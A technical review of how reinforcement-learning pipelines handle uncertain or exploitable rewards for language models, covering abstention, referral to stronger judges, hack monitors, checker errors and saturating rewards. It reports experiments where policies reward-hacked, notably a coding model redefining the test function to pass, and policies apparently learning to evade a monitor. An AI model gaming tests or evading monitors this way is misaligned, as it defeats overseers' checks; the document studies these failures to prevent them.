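GARDO, a method for image generators described in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), adds a penalty only to samples whose rewards are highly uncertain. The policy can therefore move freely where the reward model is reliable, which an ordinary KL penalty doesn't allow. GARDO also updates its reference model during training and rewards diversity, so any improvement in its results may not be due to the selective penalty.

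### The prompts that disappear

Dropping uncertain rewards changes what the policy learns from. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, each with four responses. The reward model abstains on 5 percent of the responses to easy prompts and 60 percent of those to hard ones. Hard prompts then supply about 30 percent of the remaining responses.

The loss of training signal exceeds this share because GRPO needs at least two scored responses to the same prompt. If the abstentions are independent, 48 percent of the hard prompts have one score or none and provide no training signal. Giving the scored hard responses more weight would restore the balance between easy and hard prompts, but it wouldn't bring back the kinds of hard response that the reward model couldn't score. The policy stays about as weak on those as it was before training, while its average reward on the remaining data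 may look excellent.

Dropping hard cases can still be better if their rewards would have misled the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing hard examples consistently improved results over training on the full dataset, and suggests that their rewards may have been noisy or unstable. Training on 61 examples where an 8-billion-parameter model's sampled predictions disagreed gave a score of 0.88, compared with 0.86 for 601 examples that also included easy ones. The intervals overlap, so the smaller set did at least about as well. But this filter measures the policy's consistency, not the reward model's uncertainty, and the evidence comes from one classification task.

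Developers can also abstain before training starts by excluding prompts on which the reward model may be unreliable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of Nvidia reasoning models, says that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or led to collapse. The developers therefore took the prompts for this stage from the reward model's preference dataset. They also found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses better. Even on familiar prompts, the policy can drift and produce responses unfamiliar to the reward model.

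Many common filters use the reward but not its uncertainty. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes methods that select preference pairs by their reward gap, and others that remove prompts whose responses all score the same and so provide no gradient. Keeping only pairs with wide gaps removes near-ties, but a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model can produce the widest gap.

### Referring uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

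Referral keeps the hard prompts that discarding would lose, but it takes more computation. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that runs during policy training. Its reward model reads a prompt with two responses and directly predicts the gap between their rewards. Any arbitrary constant added to both rewards cancels out in the gap, so the gap's uncertainty is well defined.

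The uncertainty estimate comes from SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process), which needs only one model and one pass per pair. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch its input, which helps the embedding preserve distances between familiar and unfamiliar pairs. The final layer converts the embedding into a list of random cosine features, φ, and predicts a gap g as their weighted sum. After training, another pass over the data computes the matrix H as for a Bayesian linear head, with φ in place of the difference between two embeddings. The uncertainty of a new pair is

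u = √(1 + λφᵀH⁻¹φ),

where λ is a scaling factor. The value is close to 1 for pairs well covered by the training data and rises for unfamiliar ones. The model reports g/u as the reward gap, so with u = 1.4 a gap of 2 shrinks to 1.43 and the stated probability falls from 0.88 to 0.81.

If the uncertainty u is at or below a threshold, the pipeline uses the reward model's gap between the two responses. Otherwise it sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to judge which response is better. A tie becomes a gap of zero, and a clear verdict becomes a large gap that corresponds to near-certainty. The advantage of a response is its average gap to the other responses in the group, so the policy update doesn't need a separate score for each response.

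Xu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter reward model on the preference pairs that the Nvidia team had collected for HelpSteer2. They then compared referral by uncertainty with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Benchmark | Pairs referred | By uncertainty | At random | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
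| RewardBench | 24.1 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 2.4 |
| RewardBench | 42.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 2.5 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1.6 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 3.1 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 4.8 |

Without referral, the reward model scored 87.3 on RewardBench and 68.0 on RM-Bench, a harder test that uses misleading differences in style. The judge alone scored 92.3 and 88.1. Referring 42.5 percent of the pairs to the judge achieved most of the possible improvement on RewardBench.

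The judge takes longer over uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time when pairs are referred by uncertainty than at random. Referring 44.1 percent of RM-Bench took 3,007 seconds by uncertainty and 2,615 at random. Interpolating between the random runs suggests a gain of about 3.4 points for equal time, compared with 4.8 for an equal number of calls. The advantage was clear by both measures on RewardBench, where referring 9.2 percent by uncertainty took 245 seconds and was as accurate as referring 42.5 percent at random, which took 541 seconds.

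The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. On Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, the win rates were:

| Approximate share of pairs referred | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 6.5% | 28.9 | 26.5 |
| 9% | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 |

Referral by uncertainty beat random referral at every level, and also did so on AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended answers. Results were mixed on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations. At the lowest level of referral, random referral averaged 7.71 out of 10, while referral by uncertainty averaged 7.65, the same as no referral. The gains are small, and the paper reports one result per setting. Two of the random runs did worse on Arena-Hard than no referral, although the judge was far more accurate than the reward model on both benchmarks.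 Those two results could be due to chance, since earlier Arena-Hard scores had intervals of nearly three points either way.

Another possible explanation is that the method gives the judge's verdicts too much weight. If a clear verdict is treated as 99 percent confidence, the gap is 4.6, but the judge was right 88 percent of the time on RM-Bench, which would justify a gap of only about 2.0. The larger gap gives referred pairs too much influence on the advantages, whether they are referred at random or by uncertainty. The experiment also made a single pass over the prompts and didn't track quality during training, so it doesn't show whether referral delays overoptimization.

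The stronger judge also needs calibrated uncertainty if it is to refer its own doubtful cases to people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a cheap judge should seek further guidance when it needs to, and that its uncertainty should be calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. It warns that language models are "spotty" at reporting their uncertainty. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's uncertainty and referring the most uncertain cases to human annotators, whose labels could also extend the reward model's training data to cover the policy's new responses.

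### Penalizing or screening out suspected hacks

A coding experiment with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, compared dropping suspect responses with lowering their rewards. The model solved programming problems, but it could also earn the full reward by redefining the function that ran the tests. Without any intervention, it found this loophole within about 100 training steps and eventually exploited it on 79 percent of the evaluation problems.

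A monitor flagged suspected hacks. Flagged responses contributed nothing to the update under screening, while the penalty reduced their reward by the amount given for a correct solution. Each combination of monitor and intervention had three training runs.

With perfect flags, both methods worked. The final hacking rate was about 0 percent with the penalty and 0.9 percent with screening, and both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some hacking remained with screening because some responses redefined the test function but also solved the problem. The monitor didn't flag these, so training continued to reinforce redefining the function.

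Less accurate flags widened the difference between screening and the penalty. The experimenters used artificially corrupted flags, a probe that reads the model's internal activations, and another language model as a judge. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. The language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, though it caught 85 to 95 percent of the hacks. With this judge, two of the three screening runs ended in hacking, while the penalty still protected against it.

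The arithmetic explains much of this. A correct solution earned 3 points, and proper formatting earned 0.5. If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks and the penalty is 3, the average hack earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest but wrong solution. One penalty run failed in this way. A penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1. Screening has no such setting to raise, because the hacks it catches have no effect and those it misses still earn 3.5. If the monitor also removes many innocent responses, the few missed hacks can dominate what remains of the batch.

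False flags do more damage when flagged responses are penalized than when they are discarded, because a penalty trains the policy away from good solutions. At equal monitor accuracy, screened policies solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized ones (95 percent interval 0.3 to 4.3). This damage matters more for uncertainty flags than for hacking flags, since a response with an uncertain reward is often good. Discarding or referring a response therefore suits cases where the reward model merely lacks data, while a penalty requires independent evidence of a hack to be suitable.

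Some policies may have learned to evade the monitor. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. The language-model judge was worse on long responses, and in one run the policy's responses became much longer. There were too few such runs to establish the cause. A threshold on reward uncertainty could have the same weakness if the policy finds errors that don't raise the uncertainty estimate.

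### Rewarding the policy's own abstention

Developers can also reward the policy for saying "I don't know", which addresses the policy's uncertainty about its answer, not the reward model's uncertainty about the score. A common scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, so by Chow's rule the policy should answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially got 70 percent of grade-school math problems right, so the rule predicts a switch to abstention at λ = 2.34. At 1.25 times that value, the model still answered 94 percent of problems, because training raised its accuracy past the new threshold of 75 percent. At four times the value, it abstained on at least 99 percent, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Che,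 Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found a faster collapse on a mix of questions where answering everything loses points on average. On questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps, though it still got 94 to 97 percent right when forced to answer. Once the model almost never answers, the reward gradient and the pull of the KL penalty both nearly vanish, so any recovery comes very late. A 7-billion-parameter model began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps, and the 1.5-billion-parameter models had not recovered after 8,000. *UCPO* (2026) shows that training with a fixed positive reward for expressing uncertainty suppresses such answers in strong models and produces too many of them in weak ones. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer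 every question and report its confidence, and applying the abstention threshold only at deployment.

### When the reward model is confidently wrong

Abstention based on uncertainty does not catch confident errors, such as those shared by all members of an ensemble. Xu and colleagues' results are weak evidence of this. On the safety part of RewardBench, referring 42.5 percent of all pairs by uncertainty raised accuracy only from 89.4 to 90.0 percent, while random referral raised it to 91.6 percent. The difference is small, but it would be expected if many of the reward model's safety errors were confident.

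Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a monitor can't detect a checker's errors from the training record alone. They consider an automatic checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients have the same distribution whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. A monitor that uses only this record will therefore raise an alarm as often when the checker has accepted no wrong responses as when it has accepted many.

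The developer can't use the record to choose a correction either. The record would stay the same if the labels "correct" and "wrong" were swapped among the accepted responses, but an update that reduced errors under the original labels would then reduce correct answers. The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing else about correctness, so it no longer applies once the developer reads some of the responses.

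In their simulations, training improved correctness when 10 percent of accepted responses were errors at the start. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. Errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so an increase in that share can lead to further increases.

They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

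The remedy was to audit accepted responses for true correctness. The method adds a correction that makes audited errors less likely, after removing any part that would change the overall acceptance rate. With total acceptance unchanged, each reduction in accepted errors means an equal increase in accepted correct answers. Auditing every accepted response gave 97.2 percent correctness, and auditing a random quarter gave 95.2 percent.

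This is strong evidence that partial audits can work under favourable conditions. The audits were always right, and there was one simple flaw, which the policy already exploited often when training began. But if a flaw affects only one response in 1,000, a random audit of 200 responses has an 18 percent chance of including an example. If the policy learns to exploit the flaw in 5 percent of its responses, the same audit is almost certain to include one. Random audits will therefore tend to reveal a new flaw only after training has begun to amplify it.

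A pipeline that refers uncertain cases should still reserve part of its judging budget for randomly chosen cases, including those that the reward model scores with confidence. These audits also measure the error rate on the scores the pipeline keeps, which is needed to apply Chow's rule. They help only if the stronger judge doesn't share the reward model's flaws. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open ones made nearly uncorrelated errors, which is encouraging, but they tested fixed responses rather than responses from a policy trained to exploit the smaller model.

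## Trust set by domain in published training pipelines

A developer can also set trust for a whole domain, without estimating uncertainty for each response. The developer chooses which reward source grades the domain, how much weight or how many training steps that source gets, and how high its score can rise before further gains stop counting. Group-wise conformal calibration could supply numbers for these choices, but developers seem to make them mostly from experience.

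### DeepSeek-R1's reward schedule

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why the Chinese company DeepSeek used different reward sources for different domains when it trained its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards. To judge correctness, a program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones, and a compiler ran code against test cases. An equally weighted reward for format required the reasoning to appear between designated tags. Training lasted 10,400 steps and raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

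DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers had seen policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline.

R1 also had to write well and answer general questions, which no rule can grade, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for these tasks. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, labelled the data for the helpfulness model by comparing each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. The developers averaged the four judgments and kept only the 66,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, to reduce bias towards long answers. They trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled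 safe or unsafe. The four judgments give some indication of how doubtful each helpfulness label is, but the finished helpfulness model returns only a single score.

R1's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps. The developers used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400, because they found that more steps with these rewards "may lead to reward hacking". If each step still used 512 responses, as in the first stage, the reward models scored at most 204,800 responses, less than 4 percent of the 5.3 million on which R1-Zero trained.

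This limit on steps probably restrained the policy more than the KL penalty did. In the first stage, the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the current policy. *DeepSeek-R1* says the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings.

The evidence for reward hacking is a graph in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. But training on general prompts could erode programming skill even if the answers became more helpful. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a similar effect with verifiable rewards, where training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training on all 21 together gave stable gains. Independent judgments of helpfulness would be needed to show that R1's policy exploited the helpfulness model.

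The scores before and after each reinforcement learning stage were:

| | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 59.0 | 1534 | 77.0 | 50.1 |
| After the first stage | 74.0 | 1687 | 73.2 | 55.8 |
| Before the second stage | 78.1 | 1746 | 75.6 | 62.1 |
| After the second stage | 79.8 | 2029 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

The second stage greatly improved the scores on open-ended questions, and the programming rating rose too. But the last row combines 1,300 steps without preference rewards and 400 with them, and the table has no row for a shorter or longer preference phase. The Arena-Hard gain may also overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness data using that benchmark's prompt format.

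### Errors in rule-based checks

Rule-based checkers also make mistakes. *TinyV* (2025) finds that checkers reject correct answers to mathematics problems mainly because the response or the answer key contains ordinary language. For example, a checker with the answer key "12 km" might reject "twelve kilometres". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that such rejections become more of a problem as policies get stronger. Language models used as checkers were more accurate on fixed sets of answers, but policies hacked them more easily during training.

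*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of both kinds of error. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a checker accepts 5 percent of wrong responses and rejects 15 percent of correct ones, J is 0.80. The training signal is a fifth weaker than with a perfect checker but still favors correct responses. Training could therefore plausibly work despite many checker errors, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contends.

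The formula treats the error rates as fixed, but a policy can raise ρ⁺ by learning to write wrong responses that pass. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya, Thornley and Lin, the checker never rejected a correct response, but by the end of training it accepted about 99.4 percent of the wrong ones, so J had fallen to 0.006. That checker's flaw was deliberate, but programming tests that miss an important case have the same weakness.

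DeepSeek guarded against both kinds of error when it built test cases for 7,655 programming problems. A language model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The developers used correct submissions to filter out invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

### Holding each reward at its useful limit

DeepSeek limited the number of training steps that used preference rewards. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead limit the reward's value. Beyond a certain value, which they call the proxy point, a higher reward goes with lower quality, so they train the policy to reach that value and stay there.

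In the experiment, GPT-2 wrote the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the words matched those of a reference reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity was the proxy for true quality.

To find the proxy points, the team first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded where quality peaked. Because the two rewards are correlated, they also fitted a surface that predicted quality from both and took its highest point. That point differed from the two separate proxy points, and using it as the target gave better results.

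Let v_i be the policy's average reward from source i and θ_i the proxy point for that source. The most successful method, ξ-PPO, solves

minimize KL(π, π_init) subject to v_i = θ_i for every i.

The policy therefore stays as close as possible to its starting model while hitting each target. To enforce the targets, each reward gets a multiplier ξ_i, and the policy maximizes

−KL + Σ ξ_i (v_i − θ_i).

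The multipliers move in the direction that lowers this expression. With step size η, the update is

ξ_i ← ξ_i + η(θ_i − v_i).

Suppose a target is 0.48, the policy averages 0.45, and η is 10. The multiplier rises by 0.3, so this reward counts for more in the next policy update. If the average overshoots to 0.50, the multiplier falls by 0.2 per update. Once the multiplier turns negative, training pushes the reward back down. The method uses tanh(ξ_i) as the weight, which keeps the weight between −1 and 1.

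Moskovitz and colleagues compared several versions, with five random seeds each:

| Method | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Raise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty | Lower quality than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Raise the same sum, but keep each reward at or below its proxy point | Lower quality than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, and less stable |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the start, with each reward at or above its proxy point | Good quality, but the intent reward kept rising |
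| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the start, with each reward at its proxy point | Highest quality at the end |

All-PPO, the most literal version of a cap, did worse than holding each reward at a target. The comparison with plain PPO was fair in one important respect, because the team used ten preliminary runs to choose PPO's fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points.

The targets had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10 percent too low made quality rise faster at first but level off lower, while setting them 10 percent too high led the policy to overoptimize both rewards. With good targets, ξ-PPO stayed more stable than plain PPO when training ran three times as long as planned. Another version adjusted the targets during a single run by checking quality periodically, which saved a lot of computation.

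All versions need some access to true quality, which for open-ended writing would mean collecting human ratings. A later re-implementation in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a learned reward model and found its proxy point by plotting the policy's scores against a gold model. The original results come from a small model on one task, and neither reward was a model trained on human preferences. The constraint also applies only to averages. A policy that scores 0.38 on half of the prompts and 0.58 on the other half meets a target of 0.48, even if it is exploiting the reward on the second half.

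### Rewards that level off

A saturating transformation limits the reward for each response, so that very high scores bring almost no extra benefit. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Subtracting it removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which would otherwise determine where the reward levels off.

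The formula comes from defining a good response as one that annotators would prefer to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response is good is σ(r − r_ref). If the developer wants a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by this probability, the reward has to be its logarithm, because training with a KL penalty of strength 1 multiplies the starting probability by exp(reward).

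For example, suppose two responses have a 99 percent and a 99.9 percent chance of beating the reference. Their raw rewards differ by 2.3, so training on the raw rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten. With the transformed rewards, the factor is 1.01. At a weaker KL penalty of 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.1. A reward model is unlikely to tell two such good responses apart reliably, so training on the raw rewards causes a huge shift based on noise.

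The transformation has little effect on rewards below the reference. One more point of reward raises u by 0.97 for a response 4 points below the reference, 0.38 for one at the reference, and 0.01 for one 4 points above it. Training therefore focuses on improving poor responses.

The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose response A has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while response B has chances of 45 and 99 percent. The raw rewards have the same sum for both responses. If the two judgments are independent, the transformed rewards sum to the logarithm of the chance that a response beats the reference in both respects. They therefore favor A, whose chance is 1.8 times that of B (0.81 against 0.45).

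For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's rewards, based on 64 responses per prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". They trained a small PaLM 2 policy with 220-million-parameter reward models and several strengths of KL penalty. When they combined the two rewards, the transformed rewards gave better results than the raw ones at every level of divergence from the starting policy, according to an evaluator not used in training. With the raw rewards, quality fell once the policy had diverged far.

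*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that lowering the maximum reward during PPO reduced reward hacking, much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 did. Several S-shaped transformations of the reward worked better when centered on a reference, because the reward then changes fastest near the quality of the starting policy. A curve that rose slowly at first and levelled off abruptly led to lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later.

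These experiments used PPO, and ordinary GRPO can undo much of the benefit. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. Their transformed rewards lie between −0.02 and 0, so using them directly would barely change the policy. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.007, and the advantages become −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. These are about as large as the advantages from the raw rewards, which range from −1.34 to 1.34. A developer who uses a saturating reward should therefore leave out the division by the standard deviation.

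A saturating reward takes much less work than constrained training because it requires no measurements of true quality, but it doesn't reflect where the reward model becomes unreliable. If the reward model is already wrong at the 85th percentile, training still pushes responses up to that level. If it is accurate far beyond that level, the policy misses real improvements. The proxy point in constrained training is measured, but it limits only the average reward.

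### Reward sources in developers' reports

The division between rules and learned rewards is common. DeepSeek used it before R1, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever possible because they resist exploitation. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a medical language model trained with rules for questions with checkable answers, including diagnoses from textbooks and case histories, and with a reward model for the rest.

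*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes three kinds of reward used across more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Rules score responses precisely where they apply. Where a reference answer exists but its wording can vary, a 72-billion-parameter language model compares the response with it, which avoids many false rejections. A reward model trained on human preferences scores everything else.

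At one extreme, the developers of the Mellum 2 model used only rewards that a program can check. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), they didn't want a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". This amounts to placing no trust in reward models, and it was possible because every training prompt had a clear check for correctness.

Nvidia trains on many domains at once. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of verifiable rewards that covers chat and safety as well as mathematics and code. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a later pipeline that uses verifiable and preference rewards in the same stage and sends each environment's responses to that environment's own checker or reward model. R1 instead delayed preference rewards until the end. Both Nemotron reports mention doing "reward profiling" before training.

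DeepSeek has since changed its approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a model to judge responses as well as write them, so that its reasoning ability also improves its scoring. According to the report, the resulting scores are highly robust and need few human annotations. However, when judging, the model may accept the same false claims it makes when writing. DeepSeek also trains separate experts for different domains, then trains one model to imitate more than ten of them on responses that this model generates. Each expert's weight usually reflects its importance, not the reliability of the rewards used to train it.

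Some developers combine several reward models in one domain. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google graded translations with models including one trained on human ratings of translation errors, one that scores naturalness, and a general reward model. Because these models measure different qualities, disagreement between them would not necessarily indicate uncertainty.

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback as reward sources, alongside code execution and known answers to mathematics problems. Weight averaging combines several reward models with the same architecture into one by averaging each parameter across them. For linear heads θ_k on a shared embedding z, the combined model's score is exactly the mean of the individual scores, because averaging θ_kᵀz over k gives the same result as averaging θ_k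 first and then multiplying by z. For deep networks, the combined model's score only approximates that mean, and only if the models remain similar enough.

The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, and it can keep much of the benefit of averaging, which was the main source of improvement in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. But it returns only one score, so the pipeline can't measure how much the original models disagree. Models from different pretraining runs made the best ensembles in those experiments, but weight averaging isn't suitable for them because the same parameter can have unrelated functions in two such models.

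None of these reports mentions a per-example uncertainty estimate for policy training in its description of rewards. This omission is weak evidence that the method is not standard, since Meta disclosed a detail as small as adding a margin for Llama 2 and removing it for Llama 3. Some developers may still use such estimates, because companies leave many details out of these reports.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) tests a "soft" reward equal to the probability that a model-based checker assigns to the first token of its verdict. If the checker assigns a 70 percent probability to "correct", the response earns 0.7 instead of 1. If the checker is calibrated, this reward equals the expected value of the true reward, so it reflects the checker's doubt without adding a further penalty for uncertainty.

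Developers' reports are useful evidence of what works well enough to use in large training runs, where mistakes are expensive. But they seldom compare alternatives, and the training stages they describe often change the data, rewards and settings together. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is more informative because it keeps the training recipe fixed and tests each type of reward on both verifiable and open-ended prompts. Similarly, training R1 on the same general prompts with and without the helpfulness reward would help show whether the prompts or the reward caused the fall in programming performance.
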